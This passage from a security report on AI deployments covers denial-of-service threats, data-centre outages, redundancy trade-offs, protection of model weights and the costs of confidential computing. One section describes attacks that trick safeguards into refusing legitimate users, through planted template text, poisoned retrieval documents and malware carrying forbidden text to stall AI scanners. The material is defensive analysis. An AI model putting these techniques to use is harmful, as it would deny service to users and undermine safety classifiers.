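The two columns are not quite consistent. On a server that is never idle, the number of harmless requests served should fall by the same percentage as the share of server time that hostile requests take up. It roughly does at 4,000 tokens, but at 32,000 it fell by 49.8 per cent instead of 64.3. The harmless requests must have taken about five seconds each during the attack, compared with seven without it. The simulation used only 100 harmless prompts and ten hostile ones, so a few slow answers could explain the difference. The general result is believable, but the exact figures could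 easily differ by several points in another run.

### Using a safeguard to block its own users

An attacker can also deny service without using much computation, by getting a safeguard to refuse legitimate users. Classifiers blocked Hugging Face's own investigation by accident, but an attacker can cause the same problem deliberately.

*LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (Zhang, Xiong and Mao, 2024) is the most thorough study of attacks that make a safeguard block harmless requests. In its main scenario, the victim uses software that wraps each question in a stored template. The attacker inserts a short piece of text into the template, perhaps through a software flaw or by tricking the victim into downloading it. The safeguard then treats whatever the victim asks as dangerous. The inserted text can look like nonsense, so someone glancing at the template may not notice a threat.

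They tested the attack on Llama Guard 3, Meta's free classifier, and on two OpenAI models that can refuse requests without a separate classifier. The table shows the results when the hostile text came at the end of the request.

| Target | What the attacker could see | Safe requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | The classifier's internal parameters | 98.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Only its replies | 85.1% |
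| GPT-3.5 | Only its replies | 52.7% |
| GPT-4o | Only its replies | 15.5% |

Hostile text that worked on Llama Guard 3 worked on GPT-4o only 0.7 per cent of the time. Zhang and colleagues suggest that step-by-step reasoning protects GPT-4o, the stronger model, but most people wouldn't class it as a reasoning model, so the cause remains unclear. Newer safeguards did not always resist the attack better. With the hostile text at a random position, the attack made the first Llama Guard block 53.5 per cent of safe requests and the third block 83.5 per cent, perhaps because developers had worked on catching harmful requests and paid little attention to deliberately triggered false alarms.

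An attacker who can edit a victim's templates could probably do worse than cause refusals. The attack is more worrying where a model routinely reads text from strangers. Many companies connect a model to a searchable collection of documents and have it answer from whatever the search returns. In *Hoist with His Own Petard*, Suo, Shang and colleagues (2025) added documents containing a forbidden request to such collections, which made the model refuse to answer the user's ordinary question.

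In the version of the attack that required no knowledge of the search system, the researchers planted one document for each question they wanted to block. With GPT-4, this blocked answers to 79 per cent of the targeted questions on one collection, but only about 25 per cent on each of two others. The models tested are now old, and the rates for current ones may be very different. However, an attacker only needs to get a page into the collection, and some collections draw on websites that anyone can edit.

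Criminals have already tried something similar. *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (Schneier, 2026) describes malicious software that begins with forbidden text in a comment, which the computer ignores when it runs the program. An AI scanner that reads the file from the top may refuse to continue before it reaches the harmful part. Traditional scanners, which look for known patterns or suspicious behaviour, still work.

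Even a test feature can be used to disrupt a service. Anthropic documented a fixed string that makes its models refuse, so that developers could test how their software handles refusals. Frichette, writing on a cloud security site, points out that anyone who gets the string into a conversation can block that conversation until someone clears its history. The site now lists the technique as deprecated.

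Zhang and colleagues tried to make the classifier harder to fool by altering the input at random and by adding a protective prompt. Both methods made the attack less successful, but the safeguard then caught fewer than 30 per cent of unsafe requests and blocked more than 10 per cent of safe ones. A company that adopted either method would lose most of its protection against misuse.

Changes to the surrounding software are more promising. In a blog post on strings that trigger refusals, Olejnik recommends removing known strings before the model sees them and keeping untrusted text separate from instructions. He also recommends processing each document separately, so that one refusal can't stop a whole batch. If the model refuses to check a file, the software should record the check as incomplete and send the file to another kind of scanner. These measures would have defeated the malware's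 trick, because the file would have gone to a scanner that doesn't treat comments as requests.

Judging the model's answer together with the question, as Anthropic's exchange classifier does, should also help. If planted text surrounds a question about yeast and the answer is only about yeast, there is nothing harmful to block. This approach doesn't help when the model itself refuses to answer.

Penalties for suspicious accounts can prolong the damage from an attack. OpenAI has Astra refuse more cyber requests from accounts it considers risky, and an attacker who triggers enough alarms in a victim's name might get the victim's account treated as risky. A provider that uses these penalties needs to give users a quick way to appeal.

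### Drone strikes on Amazon's Gulf data centres

Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud company, divides its service into regions and each region into availability zones. A zone is one or more data centres with their own power, cooling and network connections. AWS designs each region to survive the loss of one zone.

On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones hit two AWS data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a strike near a third in Bahrain damaged that one too. AWS confirmed this on its public status page. *Amazon Web Services' data centres in UAE, Bahrain damaged by drone strikes* (Goel, 2026) reports that the attack caused structural damage and cut power, and that water from the fire-fighting did further harm.

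AWS's Emirates region lost two of its three zones at once, more than it was designed to handle. The third kept running, but some of its services had problems because they depended on the other two. AWS prioritized restoring its main storage and database services because many of its other products rely on them. The outage also affected people who use the services of AWS's customers. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE* lists disruptions at three large banks, two payment firms and the ride and delivery company Careem.

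AWS's Bahrain region failed more slowly. After the first availability zone went down, AWS advised customers to move to other regions, and most had done so by April, when a second zone went down and the whole region went offline. AWS said the damage "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand", according to *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*, a Reuters report in The Times of Israel.

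In September, AWS gave up on recovering anything stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the Emirati zones. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (Markovic, 2026) reports that AWS was still working on the other two Emirati zones and would give its next update on Bahrain in early 2027. Most customers in the Emirates had been able to restart elsewhere from backups or from data they could still reach, according to Geo News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (2026), an AFP report.

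Spare zones work well when failures are unrelated, such as a fire in one building and a flood in another a year later. In a war, however, one attacker has a reason to hit several buildings in the same week. Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed that they chose the Bahrain site because AWS ran American military work there. AWS declined to discuss the claim. If it is true, the other tenants went offline because they shared the site with that military work.

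An AI company in the same position could restore its service after the outage as long as it had copies of the model's weights elsewhere. But it could permanently lose customers' saved conversations, uploaded files and specially trained versions of the model if it kept them in only one region.

### Writing an availability requirement

The usual way to state an availability requirement is as a percentage of time.

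| Uptime | Downtime allowed in a year | Downtime allowed in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 87.6 hours | 7.2 hours |
| 99.9% | 8.8 hours | 43 minutes |
| 99.99% | 53 minutes | 4.3 minutes |
| 99.999% | 5.3 minutes | 26 seconds |

A service's uptime is F / (F + R), where F is the average time it runs between failures and R is the average time it takes to recover. A service that fails once every 30 days therefore has to recover within about 43 minutes to reach 99.9 per cent uptime. As with jailbreaks, a company can improve uptime by having fewer failures or by ending them sooner.

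Suppliers' outages use up part of a service's downtime allowance. If a service needs a cloud company, a network company and a login company, and each is up 99.9 per cent of the time, all three are up together 0.999³ of the time, or about 99.7 per cent, if they fail independently. That is 26 hours of downtime a year, not counting any the AI company causes itself.

An availability percentage also leaves out how the downtime is spread. One outage of 8.8 hours in a year and 525 one-minute interruptions both give 99.9 per cent availability. Someone chatting with a model would probably prefer the short interruptions, but an AI agent halfway through a six-hour task might have to start again after each one unless it saves its progress.

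Companies therefore also limit how long the service may stay down after a failure (the recovery time) and how much recent work it may lose (the recovery point). A recovery point of one hour means copying customers' data to another location at least every hour. AWS customers in Bahrain who kept no copies elsewhere had no recovery point.

Even with these additions, the requirement doesn't mention any threat, and a system that easily achieves 99.9 per cent in a quiet year may have no protection against an attack. For the fictional deployment, a fuller version might look like this:

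- In any 30 days, 99.9 per cent of valid requests get the start of an answer within five seconds.
- After the sudden loss of any one site, the service can handle 60 per cent of normal demand within 15 minutes.
- The company never loses more than an hour of customers' stored data, even if a site burns down.
- A thousand hostile accounts can't take more than a tenth of the service's output.
- The safeguards refuse no more than 1 per cent of any one customer's legitimate requests.
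- When demand exceeds capacity, free users move to a smaller model before paying customers have to wait.

The figures are invented, but an inspector could test each line. The limit on refusals has to apply to each customer separately, because an average over all customers would hide an attack that blocks 97 per cent of one hospital's requests. An ordinary uptime monitor might also miss the attack, because a refusal arrives promptly and looks like a successful reply.

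### Quotas

Quotas limit how much each account can use. The simplest kind counts requests, but *ThinkTrap* (2025) describes an attack that stays within such a limit by slowly sending prompts that need a lot of computation. A provider therefore needs to count tokens too. Guo and Tomlinson list token tracking, rate limits and load balancing among the functions of the gateway between an AI data centre and its users.

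Suppose an attacker wants to fill the whole capacity of the fictional deployment, which produces 1 million tokens a second. Each hostile request produces 17,000 tokens, at 100 tokens a second.

| Limit on each account | Accounts needed to fill the service for an hour | For a day |
|---|---|---|
| One request a minute | 3,500 | 3,500 |
| One request at a time | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 million tokens a day | 3,600 | 86,400 |

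An attack using 3,500 accounts and 60-token questions sends only about 14 kilobytes of text a second in total, so equipment that detects unusually heavy network traffic would not flag it.

A daily allowance is by far the best of the three limits against a long attack, but it does little against a short one, because each account can use up its allowance in an hour. Allowing one request at a time gives steadier protection and would hold a thousand hostile accounts to a tenth of the output, which meets the example requirement. It would also annoy honest customers whose software sends many requests at once. A provider might therefore reserve higher limits for accounts with a long record of payment, although that makes those accounts more attractive to steal.

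An attacker with enough accounts can get around any quota. Quotas may also do nothing against a flood of raw network traffic, which can overwhelm the connection before the service has checked who is sending it.

### Limits on each request

In the server simulation, lowering the limit on response length from 32,000 tokens to 4,000 cut the attackers' share of computing time from 64.3 to 27.4 per cent. But Qwen3-32B used 12,662 tokens on average for competition mathematics, so a limit of 4,000 would also cut off many of the answers people use a reasoning model for. Liu and colleagues consider such low limits impractical for this reason.

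A provider could set a low default limit and let customers pay more for a higher one. Attackers with stolen cards might still pay for it, but most free accounts would be much less useful to them.

### Queues

A queue helps with short bursts, since a customer who waits three seconds is better off than one who gets an error. It can't help for long if demand stays above capacity. If demand exceeds capacity by 10 per cent for an hour, the queue then holds six minutes of work, and new requests have to wait that long. If demand then drops to 90 per cent of capacity, the queue takes another hour to clear. By then many customers have given up waiting and resent their requests, which makes the queue longer.

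When a service is overloaded, it is better to refuse some requests early with a clear message. The provider can also let accounts take turns instead of serving requests in the order they arrive, so that an account that sends a hundred long requests mainly delays its own. This is less effective against an attacker with many accounts, because each account gets its own turn.

### Fallback models

A smaller model can serve more people with the same hardware, but its answers are worse. Switching to one helps during overload, when the machines are working but there are too many requests. It helps less when something both models depend on has failed, such as the login system or the cloud region. A company that wants a fallback for those failures has to run it somewhere else with a different supplier.

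The fallback model also needs its own safeguards. If this smaller model is easier to jailbreak, an attacker has a reason to overload the main one.

The company must also decide what to do if a classifier fails. It can keep answering without the check, which gives attackers a reason to disable the classifier, or stop answering, which turns a fault in one component into an outage for everyone. Anthropic's 2026 design could allow a compromise, because its probe sends only a small share of traffic to the separate classifier. If that classifier failed, a service built this way could hold back those requests and keep answering the rest.

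### Tested recovery

A backup is useful only if it survives whatever destroyed the original and somebody knows how to restore it. In the days after the Gulf strikes, AWS told customers to use their disaster recovery plans and restore from copies in other regions. This was good advice for customers who had such copies, but any who had never tested their plans had to use them for the first time during a war. Regular drills, in which engineers deliberately switch off a site and time the recovery, reveal missing passwords and forgotten dependencies while the original still exists. Drills don't help if the backup contains the same fault as the original, for example because a saboteur altered the weights months earlier.

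Recovery can also conflict with protection against theft. Suppose the fictional deployment loses a site and the company has to set up a new one from a surviving copy of the weights. The egress cap applies to the company as well as to a thief, so sending the copy from one site would take 8.7 days and use all the outbound capacity needed for customers' answers.

The company could lift the cap in an emergency, but a thief could then cause an emergency to steal the weights. It would be safer to store an encrypted copy of the weights at the recovery site beforehand and keep the key elsewhere, or to send an encrypted copy there on a disk. Either way, the company has one more copy to guard, and its drills should include releasing the key.

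## When is it better to harden one site, and when to spread the service over many?

An encrypted copy of the weights at a recovery site shortens an outage but gives a thief one more target. A company faces this conflict whenever it decides where to run a model. It can put its effort into hardening (making one site more difficult to attack successfully) or into redundancy (running spare copies so the service survives the loss of one).

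| Threat | Effect of adding a site | Effect of using different suppliers and software at each site |
|---|---|---|
| Service disruption | Helps if the other sites keep working | Helps, because fewer faults hit every site |
| Weight theft | Harms, because there is one more place to steal from | Harms, because the thief can pick the weakest site |
| Jailbreak | None if every site runs the same model and safeguards | Harms if the safeguards differ, because the attacker can pick the weakest |

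RAND (2024) urged AI companies to centralise all copies of their weights on a limited number of closely monitored systems, while American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) argues that the United States needs more data centres to increase redundancy. A country can largely follow both recommendations by building many data centres and keeping the weights of its strongest models in only a few.

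### Three independent sites

Suppose each of the fictional deployment's three sites works 99 per cent of the time and has a 1 per cent chance of losing the weights to a thief in any year. Suppose also that events at one site have no effect on the others. If a is the availability of each site, p is its yearly chance of theft and n is the number of sites, then

chance that all sites are down = (1 − a)ⁿ

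chance of at least one theft = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With three sites, the chance that all are down at any moment is 0.01³, or one in a million, which comes to about 32 seconds of outage a year. The yearly chance of theft is 1 − 0.99³, or about 3 per cent. Adding sites cuts outages so quickly because the service stops only when every site is down, but it raises the chance of theft because a thief needs to breach only one of them.

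Adding more spares soon does little to improve availability. AWS's *Availability with redundancy* calculates that a component that works 99.5 per cent of the time would, with two spares, have an expected downtime of about four seconds a year. Ten spares would cost five times as much and save only those four seconds. AWS therefore advises using the fewest spares that achieve the required availability. For model weights, the risk of theft is a reason to keep even fewer.

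### Failures that hit every site

Real sites are rarely independent. They may share a login system, a version of the software or a network supplier, and a common-cause failure is one event or flaw that disables several copies at once. Suppose 10 per cent of outages hit all the sites together. Each site is still down 1 per cent of the time, but 0.1 percentage points of that now come from shared failures. For three sites,

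chance that all are down ≈ 0.001 + 0.009³ ≈ 0.1 per cent

This is a thousand times the earlier figure. The table shows the result for different numbers of sites.

| Sites | Total outage a year, independent failures | Total outage a year, 10% of outages shared | Chance of theft in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87.6 hours | 87.6 hours | 1% |
| 2 | 53 minutes | 9.5 hours | 2% |
| 3 | 32 seconds | 8.8 hours | 3% |
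| 4 | 0.3 seconds | 8.8 hours | 3.9% |

If some outages hit every site at once, a fourth site would prevent only about 23 seconds of downtime a year. Halving the share of outages that hit every site, from 10 to 5 per cent, would prevent about 4.4 hours without adding a site. A company with three sites should therefore spend its next dollar on making them less alike, for example by using a second network supplier or a separate login system.

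Amazon divides its sites into availability zones with separate power, far enough apart that one tornado or earthquake is unlikely to damage several, according to AWS's *Static stability using Availability Zones*. For its basic computing service, it also installs software updates in different zones on different days, so that engineers can reverse a bad update before it reaches a second zone.

Staggering updates across sites would slow jailbreak repairs. If an AI company fixes a classifier in one day but updates three sites on successive days, the jailbreak keeps working at the last site for two days longer than at the first. The company could stagger ordinary updates and roll out safeguard updates faster, but a faulty safeguard update might then block customers everywhere.

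The path of a request also affects how much protection the extra sites give. Some faults escape automatic health checks, so the service keeps sending requests to the faulty site. For example, a damaged copy of a model might return fluent nonsense on time. If one of three zones has a fault like this and a request goes through N services, each of which picks a zone at random, the chance that the request avoids the faulty zone is

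(2/3)ᴺ

With two services, the chance is 4/9. The yeast question in the opening example goes through four services: an account check, an input classifier, the model and an output classifier. Its chance would be about 20 per cent. If all four services ran at each site and the request stayed at one site, its chance would be two thirds. AWS uses this design for some of its basic services, though it adds complexity.

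Separating sites works less well against an enemy who chooses the targets, as the drone strikes on AWS's Gulf data centres showed. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* (2026) reports that about a month after the strikes, Iran named Microsoft, Google, Nvidia and other American companies as possible targets. Iran also threatened a $30 billion data centre in the Emirates, but did not attack it. Putting everything in one building is no safer. An Anthropic and Amazon site in Indiana runs the equivalent of about 471,000 high-end processors at a known address. Against a military threat, a company needs sites in different regions, so that the same attacker cannot reach them all.

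Making sites different raises the risk of theft. Suppose each of three sites has a 1 per cent chance of theft. If they have exactly the same defences and flaws, a thief who can't get into one probably can't get into any, so the total chance of theft stays close to 1 per cent. If each has separate staff, suppliers and software, the total rises towards 3 per cent. If one of those separate sites is weaker, with a 5 per cent chance of theft, the total is about 6.9 per cent.

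### Spare capacity

The calculations so far count the service as working if any site is up, but one site can't serve the customers of three. If n equal sites have to carry the full load after losing one, their total capacity must be n/(n − 1) times normal demand, which is 200 per cent with two sites, 150 with three and 125 with five. In AWS's example, a service that needs ten servers at its busiest has to run 20 across two zones but only 15 across three.

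If the three sites fail independently, at least two are up about 99.97 per cent of the time, so a service with 150 per cent capacity would fall short for about 2.6 hours a year. Cheaper spare capacity is a better reason to add a third site than preventing total outages, because the third site reduces those very little when the sites share some failures.

The spare machines have to be running before the failure. AWS considers it less effective to start replacements afterwards, because the software that starts machines is complicated and may be impaired during a large outage. An AI company that waited would also have to find free accelerators and load the weights onto them. Until a site fails, the spare accelerators can run interruptible work, such as research experiments.

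A company that accepts a reduced service may need no spare capacity. In the example requirement, the fictional deployment had to handle 60 per cent of normal demand after losing a site. Three equal sites with just enough machines between them for normal demand could still handle 67 per cent of it after losing one.

Spare capacity also weakens the egress cap. To carry the full load after a failure, each site must be able to produce 500,000 tokens, or 2 megabytes of text, a second. If the cap always allows that rate, a thief at one site needs 5.8 days to copy the model instead of 8.7. Raising the cap only after a failure would again give the thief a reason to cause one.

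Parts of the service that store changing data need more sites than the model does. Microsoft Azure's *Two zones or three* recommends two or three zones for components that hold no lasting data, but systems that decide by majority need three zones or some other third participant in the vote. When two copies of a customer database lose contact, neither can tell whether the other has failed, and both might accept conflicting changes. With three copies, the two that can still reach each other form a majority and carry on. A model's weights don't change as it answers questions, so a company could run the model at two sites and put only a copy of the database at a third, which would then hold no weights to steal.

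### Splitting the decryption key

One way to have spare copies with less risk of theft is to encrypt the weights at each site and divide the key among the sites so that any two of the three can recover it. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way of doing this in 1979. If the key is a number k, the company picks a random number r and gives the sites these shares:

site 1: k + r

site 2: k + 2r

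site 3: k + 3r

Any two shares are enough to work out k. For example, if k is 7 and r is 5, the shares are 12, 17 and 22. Sites 1 and 2 recover the key by doubling the first share and subtracting the second, which gives 24 − 17 = 7. A real system replaces each result with its remainder after division by a large prime number, so that one share alone fits every possible key equally well.

This helps a great deal for stored copies. If a thief has a 1 per cent chance of getting the share and the encrypted weights from each site, independently of the others, the chance of getting two shares is about 0.03 per cent. The company can still recover the key if any one site burns down. The advantage disappears if the same administrator can log in at all three sites, because one stolen password then yields every share.

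The split key doesn't protect a model while it is answering questions. The AI security company Irregular explains that a site has to decrypt the weights before it can use them, even inside the protected hardware of confidential computing. A thief who can break into a running machine therefore doesn't need the key, and the chance of theft stays at about 3 per cent for three sites that all serve customers. Splitting the key is useful mainly for backups and for recovery sites that stay switched off until an emergency.

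How much risk an extra running site adds depends on its hardware. Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on a protected area in the server's ordinary processor to isolate the accelerator's memory, and Thiergart and colleagues note that suppliers don't claim to stop physical attacks on such systems. This matters most at sites where another organization's employees can open the machines.

*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, proposes a "secure weight module" to protect against attackers who could defeat today's protected hardware. This device would hold the weights and do all the computation inside a tamper-resistant boundary, with no general-purpose software and only a very narrow connection to the outside. If the device worked and companies could buy it, they could add sites with much less worry about theft. It is still a proposal, so it shouldn't affect current decisions about where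 to run a model.

### Splitting the model

A company could also divide the model so that no site holds a complete copy. A language model passes each token through a series of layers, and each of three sites could hold a third of the layers. A thief would need to break into all three sites to get a full copy, and the chance of that is one in a million under the earlier assumptions. A partial theft could still do harm, because someone with two of the three parts might try to train a replacement for the missing one.

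Dividing the model across three sites makes the service less reliable than running it at one, because all three have to be up at once. If each site is up 99 per cent of the time and they fail independently, the service is up about 97 per cent of the time (0.99³). It would be down for about 260 hours a year, compared with 88 for one site.

Replies also become slower. The model has to finish each token before it starts the next, so every token requires three trips between sites. Suppose the computation takes 10 milliseconds per token and each trip takes another 10, a typical time for sites about 2,000 kilometres apart. Each token then takes 40 milliseconds, and a 1,000-token reply takes 40 seconds instead of 10. Sites in the same city would be quicker, but one flood or missile attack could hit them all. Processing many requests at once keeps total output high but doesn't shorten the wait for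 each reply.

A less obvious problem is that the first two sites have to send out the model's activations, which are far larger than the text. If the model uses 16,384 numbers per token at two bytes each, a million tokens a second require about 33 gigabytes a second between sites, about 8,000 times as much as the text of the answers. A third of the weights could leave over such a connection in about ten seconds, so the egress cap would be useless there. The SL5 draft rules this design out by requiring each weight enclave to fit in one facility.

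Storing each third of the model at two of the three sites would let the service survive the loss of any one site, because the other two would hold the whole model between them. A thief would also need to breach only two sites, which raises the chance of a full theft to about 0.03 per cent, still far below 3 per cent. But replies would still be slow and a huge amount of data would still have to move between sites, which would probably rule out this design for a busy chat service.

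### Strong protection for the strongest model only

A third compromise is to keep the most dangerous model at one or two hardened sites and run weaker models at many ordinary ones. The weaker models serve as a fallback when a hardened site fails. A thief has many more sites to attack, but most of them hold only the weaker models.

Anthropic already sets the level of protection separately for each model. It applied its ASL-3 standard to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, but found that Claude Sonnet 4 did not approach the level of ability that would require it. A company with a policy like this could also set a maximum number of sites for each model.

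This seems the best of the three compromises for a company that serves the public, because it needs no new technology and doesn't slow anything down. But the company has to know which models are dangerous, and Anthropic said it had not determined whether Opus 4 needed the stricter protection. Some customers will also refuse the weaker model. If most of the revenue comes from the strongest model, the company will be under pressure to copy it to more sites, whatever its policy was at launch.

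### RAND's secure inference data centre

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) proposes a purpose-built SL5 facility that would do only inference, which means running a trained model. It is about the most hardened site that could still be used to answer questions.

The design divides the facility into strictly separate parts and uses data diodes, links that can physically carry information in only one direction. A typical diode has a light source at one end of an optical fibre and a detector at the other, with no equipment for sending anything back. An attacker who sends a malicious question through an inbound diode can't use the same link to receive data. Answers have to leave by another route, which needs its own controls. Diodes also make ordinary communication awkward, because the sender gets no confirmation that a message arrived.

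RAND calls for formal verification of the rules by which the separate parts exchange data. This means proving mathematically that a design obeys a rule for every possible input, whereas testing can only try some inputs. Proofs are much easier for small systems, which is one reason RAND recommends including only the features the facility needs, down to the level of circuits. A proof covers only the properties someone specified, and it can't show that the builders followed the design.

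A design exercise with several of the same features gives a better idea of what using such a place would be like. Comer and Young (2026), in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, set out to secure an AI data centre against a state attacker. Comer works at RAND, though the talk doesn't mention the August report. The two made these choices:

- The service is intermittent, and its users have to tolerate delays.
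- The software is fixed, and there is no networking.
- The equipment is custom-made for one purpose.
- Few people work on site, and physical deliveries are restricted.

Comer and Young conclude that adding controls to a general-purpose data centre has "limited upside". They offer no measurements, but the claim is plausible because an attacker can't exploit a feature that the building lacks. However, a site with few features and fixed software is poorly suited to a public chatbot, because customers expect an answer in seconds and the company couldn't repair its classifiers within days of a new jailbreak. These limits matter less when the only users are a small group of vetted officials.

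RAND acknowledges that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make its facility unsuitable for general use. It recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot deployments. The design suits national security best, because an analyst studying a secret document can often wait for an answer and would otherwise have to send the document to a less secure site. It suits emergency response less well because the service is intermittent. An agency could use such a model to plan an evacuation in advance, but someone directing ambulances needs an answer immediately.

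RAND says companies could build these facilities today with proven technologies, and it recommends starting with detailed designs and prototypes. Thiergart and colleagues are more cautious about SL5 in general and see gaps in current accelerators. Both could be right, because a site with fixed software and hardly any connections depends less on the accelerator's own defences than a research network does, where engineers constantly run new code. But RAND's strategy is a proposal, and a working prototype would be much better evidence that it can stop a state attacker.

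A company or government could also build several hardened sites. If hardening cuts a site's yearly chance of theft from 1 to 0.1 per cent, the chance of theft from any of three hardened sites is about 0.3 per cent, still lower than for one ordinary site. If each site is available 90 per cent of the time and their outages are independent, at least one is available 99.9 per cent of the time. Combining hardening with redundancy can therefore reduce both theft and disruption, and the main obstacle is cost.

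### One model on three clouds

Commercial services have instead moved toward spreading out. Anthropic offers Claude through the three largest cloud platforms, those of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and an agreement with Amazon includes expanding the service in Asia and Europe. Anthropic also uses three kinds of chip: Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium and Nvidia's GPUs, according to *Expanding our use of Google Cloud TPUs and Services*.

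This gives Anthropic diversity that a fourth identical site would not. A design flaw in one company's chips, or a mistake by one cloud's engineers, should leave the other platforms running. But Anthropic describes Amazon as its primary cloud provider for its most critical work, and the others can replace it only if they have enough spare capacity. If Amazon carried 60 per cent of the load and failed, the other two would have to handle two and a half times their usual traffic or turn many customers away.

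All three clouds run Anthropic's models, so a faulty new version of Claude could cause trouble on all of them, as could a classifier that starts blocking harmless requests. A customer who connects to Claude through two clouds is protected if one cloud fails, but would need a second model from another developer to be protected against these mistakes.

More partners also mean more people to trust with the weights. Under the ASL-3 standard, partners that host Anthropic's models have to match its own security controls. The list includes:

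- review of code by more than one person
- protection against insiders
- logs of who did what
- approval for access to deployed models
- penetration testing

Applying the same controls at every partner keeps any one of them from becoming an obvious weak point. The risks still add up, because each of three equally careful organisations has its own employees and its own undiscovered flaws.

Anthropic takes a similar approach to jailbreaks, running consistent real-time classifiers in every environment, so an attacker gains little by switching clouds. Anthropic also monitors logs and makes rapid repairs on every platform, with some technical differences. If those differences delay a repair on one cloud, people who follow jailbreak forums will have a reason to move there.

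### Conditions that favour each choice

The decision depends on how bad a theft would be compared with an outage. An extra site is worth adding if

H × c > Δp × L + K

where H is the number of hours of outage it prevents each year, c is the cost of an hour's outage, Δp is the increase in the yearly chance of theft, L is the harm a theft would do, and K is the yearly cost of the site.

Suppose a total outage costs $1 million an hour, smaller models cover any partial outage at no cost, and 10 per cent of outages hit every site. Suppose also that spreading the same machines over more buildings adds no expense, so K can be left out. A second site prevents 78 hours of total outage a year and adds about one percentage point to the chance of theft, so it is worth having unless a theft would do more than about $7.9 billion of harm. A third site prevents only another 42 minutes a year and adds about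 the same chance of theft, so it isn't worth having if a theft would do more than about $72 million of harm, which is slightly less than GPT-4 reportedly cost to train.

These figures are invented, but the gap between the second site and the third is generally large when the sites share some of their failures. L should also include harm to people outside the company. A company that counts only its own losses will open too many sites, because much of the damage from a stolen model that can help make weapons would fall on others.

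| Situation | Better choice |
|---|---|
| The weights are already public | As many sites as reliability and cost justify, since there is nothing left to steal |
| The model is no more dangerous than others that anyone can get, and customers need constant service | Several sites with different suppliers |
| A theft would be very harmful, and users can wait for answers | One hardened site, with encrypted backups elsewhere and a split key |
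| A theft would be very harmful, and users can't wait | Two or three hardened sites, with weaker models elsewhere as a fallback |
| The main danger is jailbreaks | Better safeguards, whatever the number of sites |

International agreements could give governments another reason to prefer a few sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that a country can't monitor how a rival uses a model unless it can monitor every running copy. A promising approach is to confine the weights to the data centre that trained the model and perhaps a few others. The security would have to hold against the operator's own employees, and the rival country would have to be able to check it. One stolen copy running elsewhere would defeat the arrangement, so even a second or third site needs a very good justification.

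## What do the defences cost in money, speed and staff time?

The costs of some defences are fairly clear. Anthropic's latest classifiers add about 1 per cent to computing costs, and a service with three equal sites needs 50 per cent more machines to carry its full load after losing a site. The cost of protecting the weights is harder to estimate. Engineers have measured how much confidential computing slows a model down, but hardly any figures have been published for the cost of secure buildings or the time researchers lose to security rules.

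### Confidential computing, step by step

Confidential computing lets a company run its model on a machine without trusting the machine's operator. If the fictional deployment rented one of its three sites from a cloud company, starting the model there would take four steps.

1. **Isolated memory.** The processor sets aside an area of memory and encrypts it with keys that the operating system never has. It also turns off debugging tools that could reveal what is happening inside. Hardware has to enforce this because, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic explain, an intruder could use other software to disable a barrier made only of software.
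2. **Proof of which code is running.** As the machine starts, the hardware records a fingerprint of each piece of software and signs the record. This is called attestation. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, its accelerators sign with a private key that the factory builds into the chip, and a checking service compares the record with known good values.
3. **Release of the key.** If the record matches, a key server sends the protected area the key that decrypts the weights. If someone has altered the software, the record doesn't match and the weights stay encrypted.
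4. **Encrypted links.** The processor and the accelerators encrypt what they send each other. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) notes that NVIDIA's H100 chips leave the direct links between accelerators unprotected, while the following generation, Blackwell, encrypts them.

Published accounts disagree about whether the accelerator's own memory is encrypted. *Confidential LLM Inference* says Blackwell encrypts it, but Verma and Drean (2026), in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, describe the data there as unencrypted. A buyer worried about physical attacks should ask the manufacturer.

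Attestation shows that the expected code is running, but not that it is safe. An approved program with a flaw that leaks weights will pass the check every time. For SL4 and SL5, RAND therefore also asks for an audit of everything that runs in the protected area.

### How much it slows a model down

The usual test runs the same model on the same kind of machine with the protection on, then off. Most people who publish such tests sell the technology. Asad and Grunseid, who wrote *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), work at Confidential.ai, which builds tools for the technology. Verma and Drean work at Tinfoil, which runs all its models with the protection on, and NVIDIA makes the chips. Wang, Waqas and Smith, who wrote *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026), work at Anonym, part of Mozilla.

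In the table, "adapted" means engineers had changed the software to suit confidential computing. B200 and B300 are Blackwell chips, and H200 is a later version of the H100.

| Accelerators | Model and work | Cost of the protection | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 H100 | Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 15% fewer tokens, first token 21.8% later | Wang and colleagues |
| 1 H100 | Qwen3, 30 billion | 17.5% fewer tokens, first token 27.8% later | Wang and colleagues |
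| 1 B200 | Qwen3, 8 billion, standard software | 34–39% fewer tokens | Asad and Grunseid |
| 1 B200 | Qwen2.5, 72 billion, adapted | Usually about 1% fewer tokens, 6.5% at worst | Asad and Grunseid |
| 4 B200s | MiniMax, 229 billion, adapted | 1.5% fewer tokens | Asad and Grunseid |
| 8 B200s | MiniMax, 229 billion, adapted | About 3% fewer tokens | Asad and Grunseid |
| B300 server | Qwen3.5, 397 billion, adapted | 1.0–7.5% fewer tokens | NVIDIA |
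| 8 B200s | Training models of 41 and 43 billion | 11–13% more time per step | Asad and Grunseid |
| 8 B300s or H200s | Training models of 31 and 70 billion | 18–32% less work done | Verma and Drean |

Wang and colleagues report larger drops in output than the table shows (17.7 and 21.1 per cent) because they divide the difference in speed by the slower, protected speed. The percentages in the table are relative to the unprotected speed, as in the other studies.

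NVIDIA advertises 98 per cent of normal performance, but only two of the 14 combinations of load and prompt length it tested reached that level. The average loss was still small, at about 4 per cent.

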